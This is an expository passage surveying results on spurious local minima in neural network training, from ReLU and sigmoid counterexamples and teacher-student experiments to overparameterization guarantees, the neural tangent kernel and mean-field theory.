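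A version of this result also holds for inactive neurons. If the activation has a flat segment, as ReLU does, and every neuron in one hidden layer lies on that segment, the output no longer depends on the input and the network computes a constant. When this is the best constant fit and the target is not constant, these parameters are a spurious local minimum, even if the hidden layers have only one neuron each.

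Ding and colleagues' counterexamples show that smooth activations without a straight segment can also create spurious minima. Yun and colleagues constructed a small dataset that a network with sigmoid, tanh or one of several other activations can fit exactly, but the network's loss on that dataset still has a spurious minimum.

### Fitting groups of examples

*Spurious Local Minima Are Common for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, 2021) constructs local minima in which some neurons are off. In earlier constructions, every neuron was on for every example. Liu accepts the common objection that those minima are artificial, because this rarely happens in a trained ReLU network. A ReLU network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces, and different pieces can fit different groups of examples.

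Liu's illustration uses 40 evenly spaced points on the curve y = x² between −1 and 1. One line fits the left half of the points as well as possible, and another fits the right half. The two lines meet at x = 0, in the gap between the halves. A network can produce them from a constant and two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each of which outputs zero on half the data. A small change to the weights leaves every point on the same piece, and neither piece can fit its half any better, so the network is at a local minimum.

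This fit has a mean squared error of about 0.0061, compared with 0.098 for a single line. Four lines, each fitted to ten points, would reduce the error to about 0.00037. If the network has enough neurons to produce the four lines, the two-line fit is spurious.

Liu proves that spurious local minima exist for ReLU networks with as few as two hidden layers, each with two neurons per output, if a linear model cannot fit the data. The proof covers any continuous loss and extends to convolutional networks. Larger networks have more of these minima because they can group the data in more ways. Even a network that could give every example its own linear piece has spurious minima where one piece covers several examples that it cannot fit exactly.

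This answers the objection that all the neurons must be active. However, "common" in Liu's title refers to how many such minima exist, not how often training ends at one.

### Flat minima and starting points

Another reply is that the minima are flat, so training might move a network out of them. In the three-point example, the two-neuron network has six parameters, and the local minima with both neurons active need to satisfy only two equations, p = 0 and q = 2/3, so they form a four-dimensional set. Christof and Kowalczyk show that, in general, the set has dimension at least N − d − 1 for a network with N parameters and d inputs. For a layer of inactive neurons, the dimension is at least N − 1.

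A path of constant loss leads from the three-point minimum to a point where the loss can decrease. Along this path, all the output weight first moves to the first neuron, so that v₁ = 2/3 and v₂ = 0. Then w₂ and b₂ have no effect on the output, so w₂ can increase and b₂ decrease until the second neuron switches off at x = −1 while staying on at 0 and 1. From there, raising v₂ lowers the loss.

Gradient descent does not follow this path, because the gradient is zero all along its level part. Near the path's starting point, the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from the flat set. Gradient descent with small enough steps therefore converges to the set from every nearby initialization, and these initializations have positive volume. By contrast, gradient descent from a random initialization avoids a strict saddle with probability one. SGD keeps moving on the flat set, because the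 gradient from a single example is not zero there, but the existence theorems do not show whether it escapes.

The chance that a random start is affected depends on the width and the initial offsets. Suppose the input weights and offsets in the three-point example start as independent normal random numbers with the same variance. Each neuron then has a 1/4 chance of being on for all three examples and a 1/4 chance of being off for all three. With two neurons, both are off for all three examples in 1 run out of 16, and gradient descent then never moves. With m neurons, the chance that the network starts affine on the data is 1 in 2ᵐ, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten neurons and negligible for a hundred. If the offsets start at zero, as they often do in practice, every neuron is on for exactly one of the examples at −1 and 1, so no run starts in these regions.

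These figures support the view that the simplest spurious minima matter less in wide networks. But they describe only where training starts, and a network can enter or leave a cell as its weights change. They also exclude Liu's minima, whose neurons are on for some examples and off for others, as neurons usually are at random initialization.

Weight decay makes the minima less flat but does not necessarily remove them. In the three-point example with two neurons, a penalty of 0.1 on the square of every weight and offset leaves a local minimum with a loss of about 0.80, while the exact fit ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a loss of 0.4. The four-dimensional set of minima shrinks to a one-dimensional arc, along which the two neurons share the output in different proportions. Christof and Kowalczyk report an earlier proof that, for the squared loss on finite data, a penalty on the parameters does not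 in general remove spurious minima.

In other cases this flatness is absent. Milne's *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks* studies ReLU networks with weight decay on an open set of parameters that, under some conditions, contains all the global minima. Local minima in this set are isolated, so no path of constant loss would lead out of a spurious minimum there.

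## Spurious local minima when the target is itself a small network

Safran and Shamir found spurious minima in the population loss with Gaussian inputs and labels from a teacher network that the student can copy exactly. In this setting, neither the data nor the student's capacity prevents a perfect fit. The counterexamples on finite data rely on gaps between the training inputs, where a neuron's kink can move without affecting any example, but Gaussian inputs leave no such gaps.

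### The loss in closed form

Take a teacher with k neurons and weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ, and a student with n neurons and weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. Neither network has offsets, and every output weight is 1. The loss is

L = ½ E[(Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ ReLU(vⱼ·x))²],

where E is the average over standard Gaussian inputs x. Expanding the square leaves averages of products of two ReLUs, and these have a simple formula. For vectors w and v at an angle θ, the average of ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x) is

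g(w, v) = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

The loss is then ½ Σ g(wᵢ, wₗ) − Σ g(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σ g(vⱼ, vₗ), with each sum over all pairs. For unit vectors, g falls from ½ when they point the same way to 0 when they point in opposite directions. The middle sum therefore pulls student neurons towards teacher neurons, and the first sum pushes student neurons apart.

The simplest ways to get stuck with finite data disappear, because every neuron with nonzero weights is on for exactly half of the inputs, so none is always off or always on. Averaging also smooths out the kinks of the ReLU, so the loss is twice differentiable wherever no student weight vector is zero. With one neuron in each network there are no spurious minima, because the loss falls steadily as the student's weight vector turns towards the teacher's, but they can appear when several neurons interact.

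### A certificate for a spurious minimum

Safran and Shamir studied orthonormal teachers, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. They proved that the loss has spurious minima when teacher and student both have k neurons, for every k from 6 to 20. They had no formula for the critical points, so they let gradient descent find a candidate and then proved that a true minimum lies next to it. The proof has four steps:

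1. The gradient at the candidate has length at most ε, where ε is tiny.
2. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is at least λ, which is positive.
3. Third derivatives near the candidate are at most B. Moving a distance t in any direction therefore changes the loss by at least −εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6. If ε is small enough, this is positive at a distance of about 2ε/λ. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around the candidate than at its centre, so the lowest point of the ball lies strictly inside the sphere and is a local minimum.
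4. The loss at the candidate is too high for it to reach zero anywhere in the ball, so the local minimum is not global.

Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic would leave a gap in the proof, so Safran and Shamir used software with guaranteed precision and bounded the error in the eigenvalues separately. For k = 6, they proved that a minimum lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the candidate and has a loss of at least 0.025.

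The result holds in any higher input dimension. It also covers nearly all random teachers of these widths when the dimension is high enough, because random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular and a small change to the loss does not destroy a minimum of this kind.

### How often gradient descent ends at one

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a certified spurious minimum.

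| Teacher neurons k | Student with k neurons | With k + 1 | With k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |

Gradient descent always seemed to find the global minimum with fewer than six neurons. Beyond that, the failure rate rose quickly towards 100% when the student and teacher had equal widths. The rise came later when the student had one extra neuron, but the failure rate was still higher with 19 teacher neurons and 20 student neurons than with 11 of each. No run with two or more extra neurons failed, but the experiment stopped at 20 student neurons, just as failures with one extra neuron were becoming common. Safran and Shamir conjectured that the loss might have no spurious minima once the student is sufficiently wider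 than the teacher.

The spurious minima have fairly low loss. With 20 teacher neurons, their average loss is 0.033, compared with about 0.91 for the best affine fit. They are compatible with an approximate guarantee, unlike the finite-data minima that only match an affine fit.

### Why a neuron can stay reversed

In the minimum for k = 6, five student neurons nearly match five teacher neurons. The sixth points roughly opposite to the remaining one. If the teacher vectors are the coordinate axes, the reversed neuron is

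(−0.60, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22),

and the next one is (0.31, 0.99, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05). The other four are the same with the 0.99 in a different place.

The identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2 helps to explain why this is stable. Zimmermann and colleagues use it to split the loss into two parts. One is the loss with |z|/2 as the activation in both networks. The other is

⅛ ‖Σwᵢ − Σvⱼ‖²,

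which depends only on the sums of the weight vectors. A neuron and its reverse have the same absolute value, so reversing a neuron costs nothing in the first part. In the second part it changes the sum by a vector of length 2, which costs ½. The other neurons can remove most of this cost by each tilting slightly towards the missing teacher neuron. In the example, the first coordinates add up to −0.60 + 5 × 0.31 ≈ 0.94, close to the teacher's 1, and the second part contributes only about 0.0005 to the loss.

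To turn back, the reversed neuron would have to pass through directions where it matches no teacher neuron. This would reduce the loss little along the way, because the other neurons have already corrected the sum. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) call this a compensation mechanism in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*.

This spurious minimum arises because the ReLU combines a linear part and an absolute-value part, and the same weights have to fit both. Neither part creates the minimum alone, since a linear network depends only on the sum of its neurons' weight vectors, and a reversed neuron is already correct when the activation is the absolute value. A learned linear connection from input to output can help because it can fit the linear part separately.

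### Minima with much of the teacher's symmetry

The 36 weights in the k = 6 example take only five different values. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, explain this regularity through symmetry. With the coordinate axes as teacher vectors, reordering the student neurons or the input coordinates leaves the loss unchanged. Applying the same reordering to both also leaves the weights unchanged at the global minimum, where the student equals the teacher. The spurious minima keep much, but not all, of this symmetry. In the example, the weights stay the same under any such reordering that leaves the reversed neuron and its coordinate in place.

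Because so few values are unknown, Arjevani and Field could solve for them as series in the number of neurons, d. They used d inputs, d teacher neurons and d student neurons, and also trained the output weights. Their formulas hold when d is at least 9. When one neuron is reversed, each of the others tilts by about 2/d, and together these tilts make up for the 2 lost in the reversal.

| Reversed neurons | Loss for large d | Number of copies per global minimum |
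|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.297/d | d |
| 2 | 0.595/d | d(d − 1)/2 |
| 3 | 0.892/d | d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 |

Each reversed neuron adds about the same amount to the loss, and this amount shrinks as the network grows because more neurons share the compensation. The copies in the last column differ in which neurons are reversed. With d = 20, there are 190 minima with two reversed neurons for every global minimum. Arjevani and Field suggest that such counts may roughly indicate how likely a run is to end in each family, which would fit the rise in failure rates with k. But the counts don't measure how large a region of starting points leads to each minimum.

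In another group of minima, all or nearly all the neurons are reversed. As d grows, their loss tends to ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18, rather than to zero. Training from standard random starting points seems to reach the families in the table more often, and Arjevani and Field could not explain why.

Treating d as a continuous variable, they also found that the family with one reversed neuron changes from saddles to minima at d ≈ 5.71, which agrees with the first certified minimum at six neurons. In small networks, too few neurons share the compensation for the reversed one to make the critical point a minimum.

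Curvature barely distinguishes these minima from global ones. Arjevani and Field proved that, when the output weights are fixed at 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues at the spurious and global minima agree up to terms of order 1/√d.

### Splitting a neuron

Neuron splitting turns a critical point of one network into critical points of a wider one. It replaces a neuron w with two neurons, αw and (1 − α)w, for some α between 0 and 1. Because of the ReLU's scaling symmetry, the output and the loss stay the same. The gradient is still zero, but the wider network's parameters can move in new directions. Whether any of these directions lowers the loss depends on the error at inputs where w·x = 0, the boundary where the neuron switches on.

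Suppose one copy moves by a small vector u and the other by −u. Their sum is still w, so their combined output changes only near the crease, where one copy can be on while the other is off. There the pair's output is slightly higher than the single neuron's was. If, for some u, the student's output along the crease was too low on average, with each input weighted by (u·x)², the increase lowers the loss at second order and the split point is a strict saddle. If the output was too high on this weighted average for every u, moving the copies apart raises the loss.

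In matrix factorisation, a spare column always provides an escape from a suboptimal critical point, because the change it makes to the product can have either sign. But two copies of a ReLU neuron with positive output weights can only add output along the crease, where the neuron switches on, so a spare neuron may not help.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that when the teacher is orthonormal, spurious minima can often be escaped by splitting a neuron. If the student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k, then at least one neuron can be split to turn the minimum into a saddle, whatever the value of α. A ReLU neuron's average output is proportional to the length of its weight vector, so the condition on lengths means that the student's average output is no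 higher than the teacher's. In the k = 6 example the lengths add up to about 5.98, which just meets this condition.

Safran and colleagues could not prove that every minimum meets the condition, but the minima that gradient descent found in their experiments did. Whichever neuron was split, these minima generally became saddles. A global minimum stays global however its neurons are split. Adding a neuron therefore preserves the global minima but turns many of the spurious ones into saddles, which gradient descent can escape. This may explain why a single extra neuron helps so much.

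Adding neurons also makes the landscape near the global minima less regular. When the trained network and the target have the same width, the loss is strongly convex around each global minimum, so gradient descent converges to it from any nearby start. With even one extra neuron, the global minima form continuous sets, and points with negative curvature lie arbitrarily close to them. Safran and colleagues showed that the loss still curves upwards in most directions away from these sets.

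The splitting theorem covers only points inherited from a narrower network. As Safran and colleagues point out, the wider network may also have new minima. Safran and Shamir's smallest example with an extra neuron, for k = 8 and n = 9, is a minimum that cannot come from splitting. Two of its student neurons point against the same teacher neuron, but their directions differ too clearly for them to be copies of one neuron.

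### Which minima survive extra neurons

Huang and colleagues followed families of minima as the student grows. The loss depends on the weights only through the inner products among student vectors and between student and teacher vectors, so gradient flow gives a closed set of equations for these inner products, whatever the input dimension. If all reversed neurons are assumed to behave alike, and all the remaining neurons are too, finding critical points when student and teacher have equal widths reduces to solving 11 equations. The solutions form families indexed by the number of reversed neurons.

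Huang and colleagues then ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with 17 orthonormal teacher neurons.

| Reversed neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The table leaves out about 4% of the runs with 17 student neurons and 19% of those with 18. With one extra neuron, the family with a single reversed neuron disappears from these runs, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution for it in the equations. Families with two or more reversed neurons remain. The extra neuron has substantial weights of its own in these minima, so they are new minima rather than old ones with an idle neuron added. This is consistent with the splitting theorem, which does not cover new minima.

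The size of the improvement varies between experiments. In a separate comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report that plain gradient descent succeeded in 64% of runs with one extra neuron and only 77.5% with two. When they also trained the output weights, the figures were 68% and 99.5%. Safran and Shamir's results for the same widths imply success rates of about 77% and 100%. The benefit is large in all these experiments, but they do not show that two extra neurons always suffice, even for orthonormal teachers.

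Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not avoid the problem in this model. In high dimensions and with small enough steps, SGD on fresh examples follows the same equations as gradient flow, so it has the same stable end points.

### A teacher for which no width is enough

Zimmermann and colleagues built their three-neuron teacher, which has spurious minima at every student width from three up, with two inputs and neurons of length 1 at angles 0, 5π/6 and 4π/3 (0°, 150° and 240°). For a student with three neurons, there is a spurious minimum very close to these values:

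| Student neuron | Length | Angle | Nearly opposite teacher neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.000 | 319.9° | 150° |
| second | 1.391 | 190.1° | 0° |
| third | 0.604 | 65.4° | 240° |

Each of the three student neurons points within about 10° of the direction opposite a teacher neuron. The three teacher vectors nearly cancel, with a sum of about (−0.37, −0.37), so reversing all of them changes the sum very little. Small adjustments compensate for the remaining difference. The loss is about 0.004, compared with about 0.22 for the best affine fit.

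Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this minimum exists by simplifying one step of Safran and Shamir's method. They showed that the curvature is positive throughout a small box around the candidate, rather than bounding third derivatives. This and the tiny gradient at the centre imply that the box contains exactly one minimum. The teacher neuron at angle 0 has a kink that no student neuron in the box shares, so the two networks cannot compute the same function and the loss cannot be zero.

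Splitting the third neuron into copies then extends the minimum to every larger width. The student's output is too high along this neuron's crease. For inputs of length 1, the student's outputs at the two ends of the crease add up to about 2.11, while the teacher's add up to about 2.00. Separating the copies raises the student's output there further, which increases the loss.

The full argument must show that no small change to the wider network lowers the loss. After any such change, the copies can be merged back into one neuron with their total length and their length-weighted average angle. Merging never raises the loss, because of the excess output along the crease. The merged network has three neurons and lies close to the original minimum, so its loss, and therefore the changed network's loss, is at least the minimum's. This works for any number of copies, and the proof checker Lean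 has verified the result.

The extra neurons in this construction add no new directions. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that with two inputs this redundancy is unavoidable in very wide students. If all output weights are positive, a critical point has at most twice as many distinct neuron directions as the teacher has neurons. This teacher has three neurons, so the limit is six, even if the student has a thousand neurons.

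Zimmermann and colleagues trained the output weights, whereas Safran and Shamir fixed them at 1, but this does not affect whether the points are minima, because a positive output weight can be absorbed into the length of the input vector. In the wider networks, however, training the output weights opens a path to a saddle. Output weight can move from one copy to another without changing the loss until one copy's weight becomes negative. Separating the copies then reduces the output along the crease, and the point is a saddle. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, found similar sets that contain both minima and saddles for smooth activations on finite data. As in the three-point example, nothing drives gradient descent along the level path to the saddle.

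The counterexample rules out a general theorem that adding enough neurons removes every spurious minimum for every ReLU teacher. It does not refute Safran and Shamir's conjecture for orthonormal teachers. It relies on three teacher vectors in a plane nearly cancelling, and three vectors in a plane cannot be orthonormal, or even linearly independent. With an orthonormal teacher, a sufficiently wide student might still have no spurious minima. The counterexample also does not show how often training ends at the new minima.

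## What extra width does and does not guarantee

A network whose hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples can usually fit any labels. On N examples, the layer's outputs form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per example. If this matrix has rank N, some choice of output weights fits every label exactly, and finding those weights is a linear problem. This makes it plausible that such a wide network has no spurious minima, and for more than twenty years there appeared to be a proof that it has none.

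### The claim from the 1990s

According to the theorem, every local minimum is global for a network with one hidden layer, the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and the squared loss. The width must be at least N, and one input coordinate must take a different value on every example. Ding and colleagues point out that a 1996 survey treated the theorem as one of the main results on neural network optimisation. Later attempts to extend it to deep networks produced only weaker statements about valleys.

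The proof established that an arbitrarily small change to any parameter setting can reach a point from which a strictly descending path leads to a global minimum. The change can raise the rank of the hidden outputs to N, after which the path only has to adjust the output weights. The original point can still be a local minimum, as Sun and colleagues show with the loss (1 − vφ(w))², where φ(t) = −(t − 1)²/8.

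By the one-neuron condition given earlier, v = w = 1 is a spurious local minimum with a loss of 1, because φ reaches its maximum of zero there and v is positive. Moving w to 1.1, where φ(w) = −0.00125, raises the loss to about 1.0025. The loss then falls steadily as v decreases, reaching 0 at v = −800. This descending path starts very close to the minimum but at a slightly higher loss, so v = w = 1 is still a local minimum.

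### A spurious minimum at any width

Ding and colleagues showed that the conclusion of this faulty proof is also false. Their construction works on the three examples used earlier, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). In this case, each of the m sigmoid neurons has input weight 0, offset 1 and output weight 0.912/m. Each neuron outputs about 0.731 on every example, so the network computes the best constant fit, as in the ReLU example, with an error of 2/3.

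The sigmoid is concave at positive inputs, so after any small change to the weights, each neuron's output at 0 is at least the average of its outputs at −1 and 1. The output weights stay positive, so the same is true of the network's output. The labels are high at −1 and 1 and low at 0, so no small change can bring the error below 2/3. With three or more neurons, other weights fit the data exactly, so the minimum is spurious however large m is. This example needs only a curved piece of the activation, unlike the affine-fit minima of ReLU networks on the same data, which need a linear piece.

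The general theorem shows that, for almost any inputs, there are labels for which the loss has a spurious minimum. It covers networks of any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. It also requires that the activation and its first and second derivatives are all nonzero at some point, which holds for sigmoid and most other smooth activations. In a deep network, Ding and colleagues set the first layer's weights to zero and make all later weights positive, so that the effect of the activation's curvature keeps a known sign through the layers.

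The theorem applies only if there are more than d²/2 + 3d/2 training examples, where d is the number of inputs to the network. For images of 784 pixels, this means more than 308,504 examples, about five times as many as the standard training set of handwritten digits contains. The labels also have to satisfy exact equations, which randomly chosen labels would almost never do.

Ding and colleagues remove the condition on labels for a network with a single input and one hidden layer of at least N sigmoid neurons, trained on more than five examples. They merge all the neurons into one and find a strict local minimum of the one-neuron network. Such a minimum persists under small changes to the labels, and splitting the neuron again turns it into a local minimum of the wide network. Spurious minima therefore exist for a set of labels with positive volume.

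### Level paths out of the minima

A path of constant loss leads out of the sigmoid minimum, as it does for the ReLU minima on the same data. Along it, output weight shifts between the identical neurons until one neuron's output weight is negative. Increasing that neuron's input weight then lowers the loss, so the minimum is not at the bottom of a spurious valley.

Venturi and colleagues proved that a path of this kind exists from every parameter setting if the network has one hidden layer of at least N neurons. The theorem holds for any continuous activation and any convex loss. The path has three stages:

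1. If the hidden outputs have rank below N, some neurons are redundant, because their outputs on the training examples are combinations of the other neurons' outputs. Shift their output weights onto those other neurons in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged.
2. The redundant neurons now have output weights of zero, so their input weights can change without affecting the loss. Change them until the hidden outputs have the highest rank that the activation allows, which is usually N.
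3. Some choice of output weights now gives the lowest possible loss. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises along the straight line to them.

All the descent happens in the last layer, where the task is ordinary regression on fixed features. Venturi and colleagues warn that the proof bypasses the geometry that matters for the population loss, where N is effectively infinite. For that loss, they show that with at least two input dimensions and a nonnegative activation such as ReLU or sigmoid, for every width there is a data distribution that creates arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. These valleys have positive volume, so a random start can land in one.

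They also found that a random start usually does better than this worst case. For ReLU and similar activations, and a sufficiently regular target, a network with p random neurons has, with high probability, a path along which the loss never increases and ends within roughly 1/p of the best possible. Again, the path changes only the output weights. Venturi and colleagues note that training only the last layer usually works less well in practice than training both, so the proof leaves out part of what makes gradient descent effective.

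### Deep networks and the one extra neuron

Nguyen's *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) extended the path argument to deep networks with one hidden layer of at least N neurons. Once that layer's outputs have rank N, they serve as new training inputs for the layers above. Those layers must become narrower towards the output, and the activation must be strictly monotonic and take every real value. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat, meets this condition. We can then work backwards from any desired output to weights that produce it. Moving the output in a straight line towards the labels never raises a convex loss, so there are no spurious valleys.

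For ordinary ReLU, which is not invertible, Nguyen's theorem requires at least N neurons in every hidden layer. Sun and colleagues describe a related theorem that covers any continuous activation and needs only the last hidden layer to be that wide. It rules out spurious basins, which are bounded regions strictly lower than everything immediately around them. This is weaker than ruling out spurious valleys, which can also slope away to infinity.

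Even this guarantee can fail with fewer than N neurons. Sun and colleagues report that for any N distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are labels and a network with N − 1 neurons whose loss has a strict spurious minimum. The example uses specially chosen activations, so it does not show that ordinary networks become hard to train at that width.

At a width of exactly N there are no spurious valleys, but the solutions may lie in several separate valleys. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that with N + 1 neurons in the first hidden layer they all lie in one, under similar conditions on the activation and the other layers. N neurons can be too few, for example, when a two-layer network is trained on N examples whose label vectors are linearly independent. Every exact fit then needs an invertible N by N matrix of hidden outputs. Swapping two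 neurons gives another exact fit but changes the sign of the determinant, so any continuous path between the two solutions passes through a determinant of zero, where an exact fit is impossible. The two branches of solutions to vw = 1 are separate for much the same reason. With a spare neuron, the network can make the swap one neuron at a time while the loss stays constant.

None of these theorems rules out flat spurious minima. Nguyen also cautions that gradient descent may still fail because of saddle points or a bad starting point.

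### Counting weights instead of neurons

If a training set has N labels, a layer with N neurons and d inputs has Nd weights, which is d times the number of labels. Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, obtained a guarantee for a network with one hidden layer when the first layer has at least N weights, which takes only N/d neurons.

Their proof uses the gradient with respect to the first layer. At a local minimum where the loss is differentiable, each neuron i gives the equation

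Σₙ eₙ aᵢₙ xₙ = 0,

where eₙ is the error on example n, xₙ is the input vector and aᵢₙ is the slope of the neuron's activation on that example. A network with m neurons therefore gives md linear equations for the N errors. If the equations have rank N, their only solution is that every error is zero.

Having enough equations is not sufficient, because they may repeat one another. If every neuron is on for every example, all the slopes are equal and each neuron gives the same d equations. This happens at the affine-fit minima. Soudry and Carmon avoid this repetition by multiplying each neuron's output on each example by a separate random number, much as dropout randomly switches neurons off during training. For leaky ReLU, squared loss and one output, they prove that every differentiable local minimum then has zero loss, for almost every dataset and almost every draw of the random numbers.

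The theorem relies heavily on the noise, which gives the network a separate random factor for every neuron and example, so even a neuron that is always on no longer computes a linear function of the data. Soudry and Carmon call the noise purely a proof strategy. The theorem concerns the loss for one fixed draw of the noise, while dropout in practice redraws it at every step.

In deeper networks, the theorem covers only the last two weight matrices. If the matrix between the last two hidden layers has at least N weights and the earlier layers are fixed at almost any values, every differentiable local minimum over the last two matrices is global. Training all layers together could still end at a spurious minimum, but Soudry and Carmon show that a tiny random perturbation, followed by freezing the earlier layers, would remove it.

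### Most activation patterns have no bad minima

The noise is unnecessary if one accepts some exceptions. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) considers the activation pattern of a ReLU network, a table of zeros and ones that records which neurons are on for which examples. For m neurons and N examples, there are 2ᵐᴺ possible tables. A large random square matrix of zeros and ones is almost always invertible, so the gradient equations have rank N for most patterns.

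For almost every dataset, if the width m is at least N/d and at least of order log(N/(εd)), then in all but a fraction ε of the patterns, every differentiable critical point with no zero output weights is a global minimum. Soudry and Carmon needed nearly the same width, but their result also required noise.

However, most of the patterns in this count may never occur. With ten examples and two inputs, a neuron without an offset can produce only 20 of the 1,024 conceivable on-off sequences. With ten such neurons, fewer than 1 in 10¹⁷ of the patterns can occur, so all of those could be among the exceptions. Every pattern can occur if there are at least as many inputs as examples and the examples are in general position. Karhadkar and colleagues state the result for possible patterns in that case.

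With a single input and offsets, each neuron switches once along the line, so N examples allow 2N possible patterns. The network needs neurons with enough different switching points, and the theorem requires 2N ln(N/ε) neurons, or about 23,000 for 1,000 examples and ε = 1%. That is many more than N, but the result also covers minima at the kinks between patterns, which the general theorem leaves out.

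Counting regions also gives a tiny region of parameter space the same weight as a huge one. Karhadkar and colleagues therefore bounded the probability that normally distributed random weights give equations of full rank. The width this bound requires depends on how easily a random neuron can distinguish the examples. If two examples of unit length have an inner product of 0.99 and there are 784 inputs, the bound requires more than 44,000 neurons to guarantee a 99% chance of full rank. Fewer may be enough in practice. In their experiments on random data, the width needed for full rank grew linearly with the number of examples, and more slowly when there were more inputs.

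Even the volume result covers only random weights. Weights do not stay random during training, so a run can cross into one of the exceptional patterns. A pattern without spurious minima may also contain no global minimum, in which case training has to leave it to reach zero loss.

### Very wide networks near their starting point

The proofs that gradient descent stays in a good region of a very wide network's landscape use the gradient with respect to all P parameters. Let G be the matrix whose column n is the gradient of the network's output on example n, and let e be the vector of errors. The gradient of the total squared error is 2Ge, so if G has rank N, the only critical points are exact fits. Under gradient flow the errors obey

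de/dt = −2Ke, with K = GᵀG.

The N by N matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above some λ > 0 throughout training, the total squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4λt).

In a very wide network with standard scaling, K barely changes during training. The network has so many neurons that it can fit the data with only a slight change to each neuron's weights. Its outputs are therefore almost linear in the parameters, and training behaves like linear regression on the features present at initialisation.

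*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* reviews the widths that such proofs require. Early proofs needed at least on the order of N⁶ neurons. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi later required only that the square root of the number of parameters exceed N. For the logistic loss, which is used in classification, Ji and Telgarsky reduced the required width of a two-layer ReLU network to a power of log N.

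The table compares the thresholds for a network with one hidden layer trained on 60,000 examples with 784 inputs. The last two rows omit constants and other factors that depend on the data.

| Guarantee | Condition | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable local minima are global, with fixed noise (Soudry and Carmon) | md ≥ N | 77 |
| No spurious valleys (Venturi and colleagues) | m ≥ N | 60,000 |
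| Gradient descent reaches zero loss (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi) | √P ≥ N | about 4.6 million |
| Gradient descent reaches zero loss (early proofs) | m ≥ N⁶ | about 5 × 10²⁸ |

The logistic-loss result shows that the required width is not always enormous. But its proof, like the others, relies on the parameters staying close to their starting values, whereas the hidden features of practical networks change during training. A theory in which these features stay nearly fixed cannot explain what the hidden layers learn.

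### The mean-field limit

A different scaling lets the features change even at infinite width. The network's output is the average of its neurons' outputs instead of their sum, and each neuron's parameters change substantially during training. As the number of neurons grows, a probability distribution over neuron parameters can replace the individual neurons. The output is linear in this distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution.

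The toy loss (vw − 1)² has solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Averaging their weights gives the origin, where the loss is 1. A wider network can instead place half its neurons at each solution and average their outputs, which gives an output of 1 and a loss of 0.

Convexity does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent moves neurons continuously and cannot make new ones appear elsewhere. At the spurious minima for the three-neuron teacher, for example, the extra student neurons only copy existing directions. The mean-field theorems rule out such arrangements by assuming that the starting distribution includes neurons of every kind.

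*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) explains how this assumption helps. If a limiting distribution is not a global minimum, the space of neuron parameters contains an open escape region, where the gradient keeps pushing neurons outwards. The starting distribution puts some neurons there, so their parameters would grow without bound and the flow could not converge to that limit. Therefore, if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum.

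Earlier versions of the theorem covered ReLU and similar activations, as well as bounded activations with a single output. Petit and colleagues extended it to the smooth activations GELU and SiLU, to several outputs, and to a single attention layer, the component a language model uses to relate different parts of its input. They do not prove that the flow converges, and the theorem does not give a finite width above which its conclusion holds.

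A finite network follows the mean-field equations closely only for a limited time. It also starts with finitely many neurons, and the number needed to have one near every direction grows exponentially with the input dimension. The mean-field limit explains how gradient descent could avoid spurious minima while learning features, but it does not show that a network with a few thousand neurons per layer will do so.

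### Recent bounds for finite widths

Most proofs of convergence for overparameterised networks assume infinitely small steps, infinite width or a special starting point, according to *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025). Efforts to relax these assumptions have focused on two-layer linear networks. The paper proves that gradient descent with finite steps converges at an exponential rate on these networks, for general losses and under weaker conditions on width and starting weights.

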